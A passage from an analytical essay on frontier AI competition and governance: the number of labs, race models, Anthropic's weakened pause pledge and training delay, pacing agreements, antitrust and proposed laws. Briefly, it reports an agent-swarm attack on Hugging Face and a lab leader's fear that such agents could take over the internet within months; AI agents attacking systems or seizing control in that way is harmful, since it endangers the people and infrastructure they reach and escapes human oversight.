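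OpenAI imitated Anthropic in publishing a safety framework and in promising to admit embedded evaluators, but neither case shows that the risk fell. Amodei himself admits that a leading company has more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* makes this objection more strongly, arguing that Anthropic makes its rivals race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice, and that even its best practice is far from good enough. It also warns that job candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the companies they turn down.

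Amodei thinks the strategy works to some extent for companies that aren't in the lead, but it depends on the company having something rivals want to match, such as prestige with researchers or customers. The strategy is a fairly good reason to want one careful lab near the frontier, but a weak reason to want dozens of neolabs that few customers have heard of.

Having several strong developers also limits how much power any one of them has. If one company had by far the most capable AI, its managers, or a government that controlled the company, could use the AI against competitors or political opponents, who would have nothing comparable to defend themselves with. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, a third company at the frontier would do more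 to balance power than many smaller ones. That company would also need to be independent, which is difficult for a spin-out that gets its money and compute from Google.

Different developers may also notice different problems. Suppose every lab's models have the same dangerous flaw, and each lab has a 20% chance of finding it. By the same formula as before, the chance that at least one lab finds it is 67% with five labs and 99.9% with 30. Having more labs only helps if they look in different places and warn one another. People who trained at the same parent lab may share its blind spots, so a company with an unusual method, such as AMI Labs, could add more to the search than another developer of language models.

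The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should aim for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, instead of trying to limit who has the technology. They think such limits are hard to enforce and make society depend on a few companies, whose failures then affect everyone. DeepSeek's progress, with little sign of help from former frontier-lab staff, supports the claim that limits are hard to enforce.

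Resilience lowers the harm from each failure, so it can offset an increase in the number of developers. If there are six times as many developers and each is as dangerous as before, the expected harm stays the same as long as each failure does a sixth of the damage. Such a reduction is more realistic for hacking, where hospitals can keep backups and learn from small attacks, than for an engineered pandemic. Resilience is no help in a disaster that nobody survives. Whether to limit the number of developers therefore depends largely on which disasters seem most likely.

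### What competition has done to safety promises

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is unusually direct evidence that competition can weaken safety practice, because the new policy makes caution depend on how close rivals are.

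The number of rivals also matters. In Armstrong's race model, the average gap between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams and μ is the range of possible capability. With two teams, the leader is ahead by a third of that range on average, but with five the gap is only a sixth, so a promise to pause when comfortably ahead would seldom apply in a crowded race.

Yet later that year Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its rivals. It delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also reassigned dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was reassigning more than 100 others. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that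 model for research on making future models more capable.

Critics think these steps are too small or impossible to check. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability, in which case six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, notes that no outsider saw the original training schedule and that Anthropic kept releasing products. It also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". If so, the company expected the delay to set it back against competitors and went ahead anyway. Competition seems to have weakened Anthropic's open-ended promise more than its willingness to accept a short delay, though we can't tell from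 one company's choices what a smaller lab with less money would do.

Lab leaders' calls to slow down are further evidence that they feel this pressure. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what could go wrong. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. His plan began with evaluators inside each lab, which Anthropic could arrange alone, but limiting the rate of progress would require companies and governments to work together.

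Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the Anthropic CEO's call for the AI industry to slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do little about accidents inside the labs.

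### How many labs an agreement has to cover

Gan's model suggests that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of three labs slows to the pace that would suit all of them, its rivals cut capability research only from 50% of their compute to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring. A voluntary agreement wouldn't last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. The White House Accord, which six AI and chip companies signed in September, covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

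An agreement that depends on every lab keeping its word is more fragile when there are more labs. If each lab independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two labs, 59% with five and 4% with 30. More labs would also be harder to monitor. METR has six people at Anthropic, and the same arrangement at 30 labs would need 180 people.

Most small labs wouldn't need to sign an agreement to delay at first, because they couldn't overtake the leaders during a short delay. But a delay helps them catch up. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60–90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. If this set the leaders back by the full wait while developers of open-weight models continued as before, the leaders would lose about 30% to 75% of their four-to-seven-month lead. In practice they would probably lose less, because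 they could do other research while they waited, and rivals that copy them would have less to copy.

An agreement among a few labs is easier to negotiate, but it looks more like a cartel. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an American court could treat a promise to slow down together as an illegal restriction of output, whatever the safety reasons. A joint investment in safety research would be easier to defend if each company still set its own timetable. A lawsuit has already accused four labs of illegally agreeing to slow down (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

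AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". But the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any frontier lab with a concrete concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

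A law avoids the cartel problem and can bind labs that don't exist yet. But it could still protect large companies from competition, which is why David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a similar argument. The waiting period could be especially expensive for a new lab. For Reflection, 60–90 days of computing power cost $300–450 million, or 7–10% of all the money it has raised. An established lab could use the same chips to serve paying customers while it waited.

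However, Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies with models at or near the frontier. Most neolabs would be exempt until they got close, so the law would cover perhaps a handful of companies, no matter how many were founded. The government would need to know when a lab was getting close, which is difficult if the lab, like SSI, releases nothing.

There was still no such law by early December, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). An American law also wouldn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot unless China agreed to something similar. Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development".
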